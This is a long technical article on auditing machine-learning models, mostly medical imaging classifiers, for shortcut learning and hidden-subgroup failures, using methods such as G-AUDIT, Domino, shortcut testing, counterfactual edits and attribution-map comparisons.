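When the disease affects the input, as it does in an X-ray, a model could predict the tag fairly well without looking at it. Since 90% of sick patients in the sample have a tag, the model would only need to diagnose the disease. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models for sick and healthy patients. It doesn't do this when the input causes the outcome, because splitting patients by outcome could then create a false association. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so a model could seem to detect injuries when it is only picking up signs of disease.

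Attributes with high utility and high detectability are the most likely shortcuts. But the true sign of a disease also scores highly on both, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are legitimate.

### What G-AUDIT flagged in images, text and tables

Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

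| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. Image size probably matters because it indicates which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, but the models could still infer the original height and width. Sex and skin colour had the lowest utility, and an audit of only those two attributes would have missed the three riskiest.

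The text dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records, and the task was to recognise stigmatising language about patients. A word such as "claims" can imply doubt about what a patient said or refer to insurance. For two of the three kinds of language studied, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups unequally, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

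In tabular data, the attributes can themselves be inputs to the model. When the task was to predict death from 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes indicated that a measurement was missing. A missing temperature, for example, appeared as a negative number. A hospital's rules for ordering tests can affect which results are missing, so a model that learned those rules could fail at a hospital with different ones.

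### Estimating the worst case

Utility and detectability don't tell an auditor how much performance is at stake, and Drenkow and colleagues warn that the values aren't easily comparable across datasets. They therefore offer an optional calibration with an artificial attribute, such as a watermark that is always visible:

1. Add the watermark to the data so that it matches the label perfectly, then switch it in some randomly chosen cases to lower its utility.
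2. Train a model on the result.
3. Test the model once on data with the same association and once on data where the watermark always points to the wrong label.
4. Record the drop in AUC, and repeat with other levels of utility.

The auditor then looks up the drop for an artificial attribute with the same utility as the real one. For the riskiest attributes in the skin photographs, the drop was about 0.2. Some attributes in the intensive-care records gave drops of up to 0.2 for an average model.

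The X-ray model shows how extreme this test is. When the model ranks patients by predicted risk, its AUC is 0.95 on the skewed sample and would be 0.65 if the tag were unrelated to the disease. In the calibration's worst case, every healthy patient has a tag and no sick patient does, so the model ranks all healthy patients above all sick patients and its AUC is 0. Real networks can also do worse than guessing in this test. In *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, researchers added visible compression damage more often to images of malignant lesions. As the association grew stronger, performance on the reversed test set quickly fell below chance.

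Drenkow and colleagues call the estimate an approximate upper bound, because a real attribute is usually harder to detect than a watermark. But the calibration tests one attribute at a time, and a model that relies on several shortcuts could lose more than the estimate for any one of them.

G-AUDIT identifies risks in a dataset, but it doesn't show that any model uses the attributes it flags. A model may ignore an attribute with high utility if it has better true features to use. A low score also doesn't prove that an attribute is safe. In Nagarajan and colleagues' photographs of cats and dogs, the tint would have had a utility of zero, but changing it still reduced accuracy.

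G-AUDIT also needs a recorded value for each attribute, so it couldn't have ranked the tag if nobody had recorded it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures in medical imaging don't always correspond to the information developers have.

### Hidden stratification and the chest drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied what happens when a label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. They called this hidden stratification. The term is most useful when a model performs very differently on the unrecorded groups.

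Their main example was a network that detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its errors and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the treatment that Zech and colleagues had warned a model might detect instead of the disease. The radiologist then recorded which patients with collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, and the researchers compared the results:

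| Patients with a collapsed lung | AUC | Share of flagged patients who are really sick |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

About 80% of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected patients whose doctors had found the problem. The model did worst on untreated patients, who needed it most because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. These figures don't prove that the model relied on drains, since untreated cases might also be harder to see, but they do show that the overall result was misleading.

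Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe this search through errors as one of three ways to find hidden groups. Another is to list the important kinds of case in advance and label them all in the test data. When they did this for a hip-fracture model, its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures, which are simply harder to see. Labelling in advance finds only the groups that someone thought of, while searching through errors depends on the reviewer noticing a pattern.

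The third way is to let an algorithm form the groups. The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group patients with a collapsed lung by the network's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84% in one with few, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. On X-rays of bones, the same method failed to separate the groups that the researchers already knew about. It also considered only clusters of more than 100 images, which would have excluded the X-ray model's 50 missed patients.

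### How Domino finds groups

k-means groups images only by similarity. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced, also considers whether the model got them right. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Domino uses networks such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and can embed phrases in the same way.
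2. **Group.** A mixture model divides the cases into groups whose members have similar embeddings, similar true labels and similar predictions.
3. **Describe.** For each group, Domino averages the embeddings and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase that best matches the remainder from a list of candidates.

For case i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The second step chooses the groups j that maximise

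Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

P(j) is the size of the group, and the other terms measure how typical the case is of that group. The auditor chooses γ. A small γ groups images that look alike, while a large γ groups cases with the same kind of error, such as sick patients whom the model missed, even if the images have less in common.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with at least one known group on which a real or simulated model did badly. Domino found the group in 36% of them, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. They warn that such tools could give a false sense of security, because the model may also fail on groups the tool misses.

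When the bad performance came from a correlation in the training data, a much simpler method, which sorts cases by true label and prediction without looking at the images, did better than Domino's mixture model. The X-ray audit suggests why this can work. Sorting this way perfectly separates the 50 sick patients without a tag, but somebody still has to notice what their X-rays have in common.

If the data contained no mismatched patients, the model would make no errors, so neither method would find anything. G-AUDIT would still give the tag the highest possible utility, but without exceptions it couldn't distinguish reading the tag from recognising the disease.

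### Testing discovery with a known and a hidden artefact

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested whether a version of Domino could find a shortcut that an ordinary audit would miss. They added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a pattern of bright vertical lines and a hospital tag. Each artefact appeared with probability p in images of patients with an enlarged heart and with probability 1 − p in other images, where p was 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one.

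An audit that compared X-rays with and without lines found gaps that grew as p rose, but it missed the much larger gaps between the four combinations of lines and tag. Without information about either artefact, Domino still found groups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden combinations.

The test images were balanced, with p set to 0.5, so both artefacts pointed to the wrong diagnosis in 25% of them, compared with 4% of the training images when p was 0.8. Domino had formed its groups on a validation set with the same skew as the training data, so it didn't need balanced data for that step. But the validation set contained 22,263 images, so about 890 would have had both artefacts pointing to the wrong diagnosis, while a hospital with 1,000 records would have about 40 such cases at the same rate.

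Balance also makes the gaps easier to see. Bissoto and colleagues removed the true labels from Domino's grouping step so that hospitals could use it on new patients without a diagnosis. Their version groups cases only by appearance and prediction. If it sorted the X-ray audit's patients by tag and sign, the tag model's accuracy in each group would be as follows:

| What the X-ray shows | Accuracy on the skewed audit data | Accuracy on balanced data |
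|---|---|---|
| Tag and sign | 97% | 80% |
| Tag but no sign | 69% | 20% |
| Sign but no tag | 69% | 20% |
| Neither | 97% | 80% |

The gap is 28 points on the hospital's own data and 60 points on balanced data. If the groups reflected only the tag, there would be no gap on the hospital's data, just as there was no gap in accuracy between tagged and untagged patients in the audit that compared them. An auditor who uses this version should therefore also calculate sensitivity in each group once diagnoses are available.

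### Discovered groups in real X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues then used the same method on X-rays without artificial artefacts. It consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. Accuracy varied less between groups defined by recorded attributes, and none of those groups had accuracy that low. In photographs of skin lesions, one discovered group of 738 had an accuracy of 5%.

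The follow-up study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, reports accuracy from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered X-ray groups, compared with 80% to 94% across the recorded ones. In the worst group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, was 2%, so the group consisted almost entirely of patients whom the model had flagged.

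That makes the comparison with recorded groups less impressive than it looks. In any group made up only of flagged patients, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%, however good the model is, and accuracy is the share who are really sick. The study's overall figures imply that roughly 60% of all flagged patients were sick, so a random selection of them would have had about the same accuracy as the worst group, which had 61%. Because the method groups cases partly by prediction, it can produce such a group without finding any hidden type of patient. The groups below 60% in the earlier study may have the same explanation, since both studies used the same X-rays, task and method.

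Other groups were more informative. To interpret each group, the researchers compared how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside it. One group with an accuracy of 76% contained unusually many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on this group raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. However, only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

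Recorded attributes couldn't explain every group. Two groups had similar profiles, but the model's accuracy on them differed by six points, and another group had no strong association with anything recorded. The researchers suggest that doctors examine such groups, and that hospitals refer similar patients to a specialist in the meantime.

### How often discovery methods find planted groups

Nobody knows all the groups on which a real model does badly, so researchers usually test discovery methods on models they have made fail on groups they chose. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) did this by mislabelling certain kinds of training image. They first used artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they could check that the model had no other weaknesses, and then everyday photographs. Their own method,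 PlaneSpot, compresses the model's representation of each image to two dimensions before clustering.

| Method | Planted groups found in artificial pictures | Planted groups found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

For artificial pictures, a discovered group matched a planted group if at least 80% of its images belonged to the planted group, and a planted group counted as found if its matches together covered at least 80% of its images. For photographs, both thresholds were only 50%, but even the best method missed about half the planted groups. All the methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two planted groups into one. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined groups, such as "elephants with people", than with broader ones, such as "zebras". The results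 depended on settings like the minimum size of a group, which an auditor can't tune properly without already knowing which groups the model does badly on.

These figures may not apply to shortcuts, because the planted weaknesses came from wrong labels, not skewed samples. For example, the choice of embedding may matter less for shortcuts. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that clustering a network's representations can miss variation in how scanners took the pictures, because networks learn to ignore irrelevant differences between images. But a model that relies on a scanner tag has to represent it somehow. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the model's own representations did much better for groups caused by correlations than for other groups, where outside embeddings had a clear advantage.

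Newer studies haven't settled which method is best. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), the paper's own method usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot, which had won in its developers' tests. Spotlight beat Domino on groups caused by correlations. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that researchers often build their own test datasets. *CB-SLICE* (2026) prioritizes groups that contain only one kind of failure, even if this splits a planted group into several smaller ones, while Plumb and colleagues also required the groups to cover most of the planted one. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a method because of its rank in a single paper.

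### Whether people can interpret the groups

Even when a method finds a correct group, someone still has to work out what its images share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that recognised objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 images and, for each set, described the kind of image the model had trouble with. The sets came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the model's errors. The researchers then found new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

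The researchers found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among those checked, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. So discovery can help, but about a quarter of the descriptions based on Domino would have led developers to look for a problem that was small or didn't exist.

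Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be right. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on Domino and PlaneSpot. This is probably because these methods select errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it seem that the model always fails on such pictures. The three students who looked at each set also often disagreed, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot.

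Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at photographs, or worse if the relevant differences are subtle. Some newer methods offer more guidance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups images by where in the picture the evidence for a shortcut lies, using maps similar to heatmaps. Another approach searches outside data for subsets on which many models disagree.

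Like any exploratory finding, a discovered group needs checking on new cases. If a reviewer at the hospital noticed that the 50 missed patients had no tag, the next step would be to record whether each patient in a new set has a tag, including patients the model got right, and compare sensitivity with and without it. If the reviewer noticed instead that many of the 50 were lying down, the same check would show whether the model misses patients in that position more often.

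## Testing whether a model uses a suspected shortcut

A list of errors is not enough to show that a model uses a suspected shortcut, such as the scanner tag, because untagged patients might be harder to diagnose. Calling the tag a harmful shortcut involves three separate claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

| Claim | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
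| Encoding: the model's internal representation contains information about the attribute | Train a simple model to predict the attribute from the representation | Whether the model uses the information |
| Use: the model's output depends on the attribute | Change the attribute in the input and see whether the prediction changes | Whether the dependence is harmful or medically justified |
| Harm: the dependence makes predictions less accurate or less fair | Make the model more or less dependent on the attribute and compare the errors | How large the harm would be under other conditions |

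### Why encoding is not enough

The simple model in the first test is called a probe, and it is often linear. The auditor trains the probe without changing the audited model.

A probe can predict an attribute even if the audited model does not encode it. In the skewed X-ray sample, a probe could guess the tag correctly 74% of the time from the sign alone. An auditor can avoid mistaking such guesses for evidence that the model encodes the tag by testing the probe separately on sick and healthy patients, as G-AUDIT does.

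A model may encode an attribute without using it. Brown and colleagues compared two sets of models that detect fluid around the lungs, one trained on data that linked age to the disease and the other on balanced data. A probe could predict patients' ages about equally well from both sets, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the odds of being flagged changed by an average of 47% per decade of age in the first set and 1.6% in the second.

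*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for sex. One chest X-ray model was trained on 10,000 images, of which only 50 were mismatched, and another on balanced data. The balanced model did much better in its worst group, but a probe for sex had almost the same AUC on both models (0.924 and 0.909). With a different network design, balancing the data reduced the probe's AUC from 0.877 to 0.758. Training data can therefore affect encoding, but the probe's score doesn't reliably measure how much a model uses the attribute.

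Combining many detection methods doesn't solve this problem if most of them measure encoding. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, present a toolkit with more than 20 detection methods that counts how many of them flag an attribute. It looks for information about the attribute A in the representation E beyond what the diagnosis Y explains:

I(E; A | Y) > 0

Here I is mutual information, as in G-AUDIT's utility score. Taking the diagnosis into account rules out the misleading 74% result, but a model that encoded the tag but didn't use it would still meet the condition.

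Counting how many methods agree reduces false alarms. On artificial data without any shortcut, three of the 12 methods tested flagged every dataset, but no more than six flagged any one dataset. On one collection of real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 methods flagged sex, depending on the model. Without the three unreliable methods, the count fell to three to five of ten. These results make it more credible that the models encode sex, but an auditor would need other tests to show that a diagnosis depends on it.

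### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed a direct test for harm. They train many versions of a model, each encoding an attribute to a different degree, then check whether the versions with stronger encoding are less fair.

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a representation, and a head, which turns the representation into a prediction. For shortcut testing, the researchers add a second head that predicts the patient's age from the same representation. Both heads influence how the feature extractor learns. Its weights follow the combined gradient

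∇L_disease + λ ∇L_age

where each L is the loss of one head and λ is a number the researchers choose. A positive λ encourages the extractor to represent age, a negative λ encourages it to remove information about age, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic model. The test then has four steps:

1. Train models with 25 values of λ and five random seeds for each, or 125 models in total.
2. Freeze each feature extractor and train a new linear probe to predict age. The probe's average error in years measures encoding, with a larger error meaning weaker encoding.
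3. Measure unfairness as the average strength of the relationship between age and the odds of a flag, calculated separately for patients with and without the disease.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and unfairness across the models.

The researchers left out models with an AUC below 0.8, since a model can become fairer simply by becoming bad for everyone. They used the method on three kinds of diagnosis:

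| Diagnosis and training data | Attribute | Correlation | p-value | Shortcut detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | −0.224 | 0.016 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, biased data | Age | −0.668 | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced data | Age | 0.116 | 0.218 | No |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.469 | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Acne | Age | −0.177 | 0.075 | No |

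For age, a negative correlation between the probe's error and the model's unfairness indicates a shortcut, because a higher error means the model encodes less about age, and the model becomes fairer as it does so. For race, the researchers measured encoding by the probe's AUC, which rises with stronger encoding, so a shortcut produces a positive correlation.

The results for fluid around the lungs are good evidence that the method works, because the researchers controlled the skew. Sick patients were on average about three years older than healthy ones in the original data and 11 years older in the biased data. The correlation was much stronger in the biased data, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers balanced the ages.

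In detecting an enlarged heart, some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so a hospital could use one of them instead. In the original data for fluid around the lungs, models that encoded age more weakly were slightly fairer but performed worse overall. The method itself may cause part of this drop, because when an attribute is correlated with a disease, removing everything that predicts the attribute can also remove real signs of the disease.

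### The acne model and the limits of the test

The acne model was considerably less sensitive to acne in older patients, and weakening its encoding of age didn't reliably reduce this gap. Age had seemed a likely shortcut because of the gap, and because the model encoded age strongly and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. Brown and colleagues suggest that the gap may have other causes, such as how acne looks at different ages, a shortage of older patients with acne, or less accurate labels for them.

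This result shows why an auditor shouldn't infer a shortcut even when a correlation, an encoded attribute and a performance gap are all present. The result is weaker evidence that the acne model used no age shortcut, because the model's correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the chest X-rays, and chance could easily produce the difference.

Shortcut testing also doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is or how much harm it does. It detects a pattern across many models from the same training process, so it provides less information about the individual model a hospital plans to use. It also takes a lot of computation, because each suspected attribute requires training a new set of models. The auditor must already know the attribute and have labels for it, and the trained models must vary widely in how strongly they encode it.

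The hospital would again need to compare tagged patients with untagged ones, not women with men. If training removed only the tag from the representation, the model would have to use the sign, and its sensitivity would change from 100% in tagged patients and 0% in untagged patients to 80% in both groups. Without records of sick patients who have no tag, the hospital couldn't measure this change, however many models it trained.

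### Changing the input

A more direct test is to add, remove or swap the suspected feature and count how many predictions change. Each edited input is called a counterfactual because it shows how the original would look if only that feature were different. The hospital could erase the tag from every X-ray that has one and add it to every X-ray that doesn't.

The tag model would then change its prediction for all 1,000 patients, while a model that used only the sign would change none. The hospital doesn't need diagnoses to show that a model uses the tag, because the test only compares the model's own predictions. With diagnoses, the hospital can also estimate the harm. Changing a tag doesn't change whether a patient is sick, so the tag model's accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%. If the hospital only erased tags, to imitate a site that doesn't use them, the tag model would flag nobody.

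The swap also works when the data contain no mismatched patients, because it creates mismatched X-rays. In the earlier example with better scanners and no mismatched patients, three rules were equally accurate in every subgroup, but the swap separates them:

| Rule for flagging a patient | Predictions that change when the tag is swapped |
|---|---|
| The sign is present | None |
| The tag is present | All |
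| Both are present | Half: sick patients lose their flag, while healthy patients remain unflagged |

Counting changed predictions can understate a model's dependence on the tag. In the original skewed sample, the most accurate model predicts a 97% risk of disease for a patient with both the tag and the sign, and a 31% risk for the same patient without the tag. At a threshold of 30%, it would flag the patient either way. The swap would then change only half of all predictions, although it would change every patient's predicted risk by 66 points. An auditor should therefore also report the change in predicted risk.

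The edit must change only the suspected feature. If erasing a tag leaves a smudge, the model may react to the smudge. Making a similar edit in an unimportant part of the image, and checking that predictions stay the same, is a useful control. Some attributes can't be removed with a single edit. For example, erasing the metal token from the pneumonia X-rays would have left many other cues to the hospital, so a small effect would not have shown that the model ignored the hospital.

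### Counterfactual tests for text

In text, removing a suspected feature often means rewriting a sentence without changing the correct answer. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this with language models and also use them to propose the features. Their main task uses pairs of sentences, and a classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method works as follows:

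1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code. One pattern, for example, checks whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".
2. Statistical tests keep patterns that are associated with a particular label, and repeat the check on separate data. From 625 proposals, the ten highest-scoring patterns went forward.
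3. A screening step looks at mismatched cases, which contain the pattern but have a different correct label. A pattern passes if the classifier predicts the associated label more often in these cases than when the pattern is absent.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
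5. The classifier processes both versions. The pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pre-training. All ten patterns passed the screening step for both models, but the counterfactual test confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from the two sentences sharing more than two words. Without that overlap, the predicted probability that the second sentence followed from the first fell by 15 points.

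The pattern with the strongest statistical association was a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. The counterfactual test didn't confirm that either model uses this pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither does. It would be safer to call the result inconclusive, because they had only 27 pairs of original and edited examples. They calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The average drop of 7.4 points was also close to the 7.9 points for negation, which they did confirm with 421 pairs.

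The control experiment used classifiers that judge whether film reviews are positive or negative. Words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so the classifiers could still recognise a negative review from its other words. The result therefore doesn't show that they ignore sentiment.

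A confirmed pattern isn't necessarily a shortcut either. For classifiers that detect toxic online comments, all ten patterns passed the test. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, a drop of about 67 points for BERT, but insults are arguably good evidence of toxicity. Mentions of religion or race also had large effects, which is much more worrying because a classifier that relies on them may flag harmless comments about minorities.

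Relying on the confirmed patterns appeared to hurt accuracy on another sentence-pair test set, in which word overlap is often misleading. Ordinary BERT was about 52% accurate on it. Training that discounted the patterns raised accuracy to 65%, with little loss on the original task.

A person checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. A full run for the sentence-pair task cost less than $10 in language model fees and took far less work than training 125 image classifiers. The main limitation is that every pattern must be expressible as code, so the method can't detect shortcuts such as topic or writing style. It also often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one pattern. Because BERT and RoBERTa are old models, the results are better evidence about the method than about current language models.

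### Attribution maps and unknown shortcuts

An attribution map estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. For the X-ray model, a good map would highlight the corner with the tag. The auditor doesn't have to edit the image or specify a shortcut in advance, so these maps might help find unexpected shortcuts.

For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted artefacts, then tested whether attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation revealed them. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model didn't use, so an auditor relying on them could report a shortcut that doesn't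 exist.

Achara and colleagues address invisible shortcuts with OSCAR, a method that compares maps statistically instead of having a person interpret them. It needs three models: the one being audited, a reference model trained on balanced data for the same task, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute.

1. Make attribution maps for all three models on the same test images.
2. Divide each image into regions and rank them by their average importance to each model.
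3. Take each region's median rank across the images, which gives one ranking per model.
4. Remove the part of the audited and attribute models' rankings that the reference model's ranking can predict.
5. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the two rankings.

If e denotes what remains of a ranking after step 4, the result is

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

A high value means that, compared with the reference model, the audited model favours the regions that reveal the attribute. Multiplying the two standardised remainders for each region also shows which regions contribute most to the similarity.

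In chest X-ray models trained with an extreme link between sex and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as the researchers added mismatched images to the training data. In models that predicted hair colour from photographs of faces, with gender as the suspected shortcut, the correlation started higher and eventually became negative. These trends suggest that the method responds to the shortcut and doesn't just find similarities between any two models.

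Maps can still highlight the same region in two models for different reasons, so the researchers also altered the audited model's internal processing, reducing the influence of regions associated with the shortcut and increasing that of regions important to the reference model. This raised one face model's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while using randomly rearranged maps left it at 21% on average. For the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another. These results are good evidence that the maps located features the face model used, but much weaker evidence that they did so for the X-ray models.

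OSCAR works even if a person can't see the attribute, but it doesn't find unknown shortcuts, because someone must choose and label the attribute. The reference model also needs enough mismatched cases for balanced training. An auditor with the same labels and a balanced test set could measure worst-group accuracy directly, but OSCAR adds information about where in the image the shortcut might be.

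One ranking for the whole dataset can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* therefore compares the three models' maps for each image separately. The researchers also masked the regions the maps linked to the shortcut. Accuracy often stayed the same or improved, but the gap between the best and worst groups shrank in some cases and grew in others. They don't consider these results conclusive, partly because masked images are unlike any in the training data. The gaps generally narrowed when they reduced the influence of those regions inside the network and amplified the regions relevant to the task. This method also requires a known attribute.

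*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) comes closer to answering the objection about unknown shortcuts. Its method silences or adds noise to short segments of a recording to find which ones affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models then describe the most important segments, and another language model summarises the descriptions for each class. The method reports a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it. None of the models receives a list of suspected shortcuts.

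The researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, then tested them on recordings without the second sound. Recall, here the average of the shares of target and other recordings classified correctly, showed whether each classifier had learned the shortcut:

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept reported |
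|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter |
| Bird and wind | 89% | 71% | Continuous sound |
| Car and male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking |
| Dog and clock | 79% | 80% | None |

The first four drops were statistically significant, so the classifiers had learned four shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of them, and it correctly found no clock shortcut for the dog classifier. None of the three concepts appeared for classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds, which is some evidence against false positives.

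Other concepts were harder to interpret. The language models described some applause as an explosion and a small dog's bark as sneezing. They also gave "crowd noise" as a concept for an applause classifier trained without laughter, and many of its recordings contained crowds. This could be a shortcut that nobody had planted, or a sound that often accompanies applause. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the crowd noise and test the classifier again.

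Bolaños and colleagues had chosen the accompanying sounds, so they knew which concepts to look for. Their results don't show whether an auditor without that knowledge would have recognised laughter as a shortcut or known that "continuous sound" meant wind.

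## Testing a model where the shortcut no longer holds

Swapping the tag shows whether a model uses it, but the hospital also needs to know how well the model will do on real patients once the tag stops predicting the disease. Before release, the hospital can test this by rebalancing its own data so that the tag and the disease are unrelated, building a test set in which the correlation is reversed, or using data from other sites.

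### Rebalanced and reversed test sets

To rebalance the X-ray audit, the hospital could keep 50 patients from each of the four combinations of tag and diagnosis. To reverse it, the hospital could keep all 100 mismatched patients and about 11 matched ones, so that the tag points to the wrong diagnosis 90% of the time. If a model is right about a share a of the matched patients and a share b of the mismatched ones, and mismatched patients make up a share m of the test set, then

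accuracy = (1 − m)a + mb

The table compares the tag model, the sign model and a mixed model that correctly classifies 95% of matched patients and 60% of mismatched ones.

| Test set | Mismatched patients | Tag model | Sign model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own data | 10% | 90% | 80% | 91.5% |
| Rebalanced | 50% | 50% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Reversed | 90% | 10% | 80% | 63.5% |

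The mixed model is the most accurate on the hospital's own data but less accurate than the sign model on the other two sets. Reversing the correlation doubles the drop in the mixed model's accuracy, from 14 points to 28, so a reversed test set is better at exposing a weak dependence on the shortcut. However, it is worse for predicting accuracy in practice, unless the hospital has reason to expect a complete reversal.

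Both test sets reuse the same 100 mismatched patients, so they add no information beyond the accuracy in each cell. The mixed model's 60% has a margin of error of about ten points however the hospital weights it, and reducing that margin requires new cases.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) describes Colored MNIST, which researchers often use to test a model on data where the shortcut is reversed. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. The digits are then coloured red or green. In the usual version, colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training set, 80% of another and 10% of the test set, and a classifier that uses only colour would have those same accuracies. The proportions vary between papers, so Colored MNIST scores aren't always comparable.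 For example, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses 35% and 70% in training.

*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on data with the usual correlation and poorly on data where it was reversed. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers added another dataset with a reversed correlation to the training data. An auditor should therefore check that the developer hasn't already trained the model on data like the test set.

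Fully reversing the correlation is also close to the worst case for a model that relies on colour. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches for the target data that give a model its highest error, within stated assumptions about what may change. For a model that relied on colour, the search found data with the correlation reversed, on which the model's error rate was near 100%.

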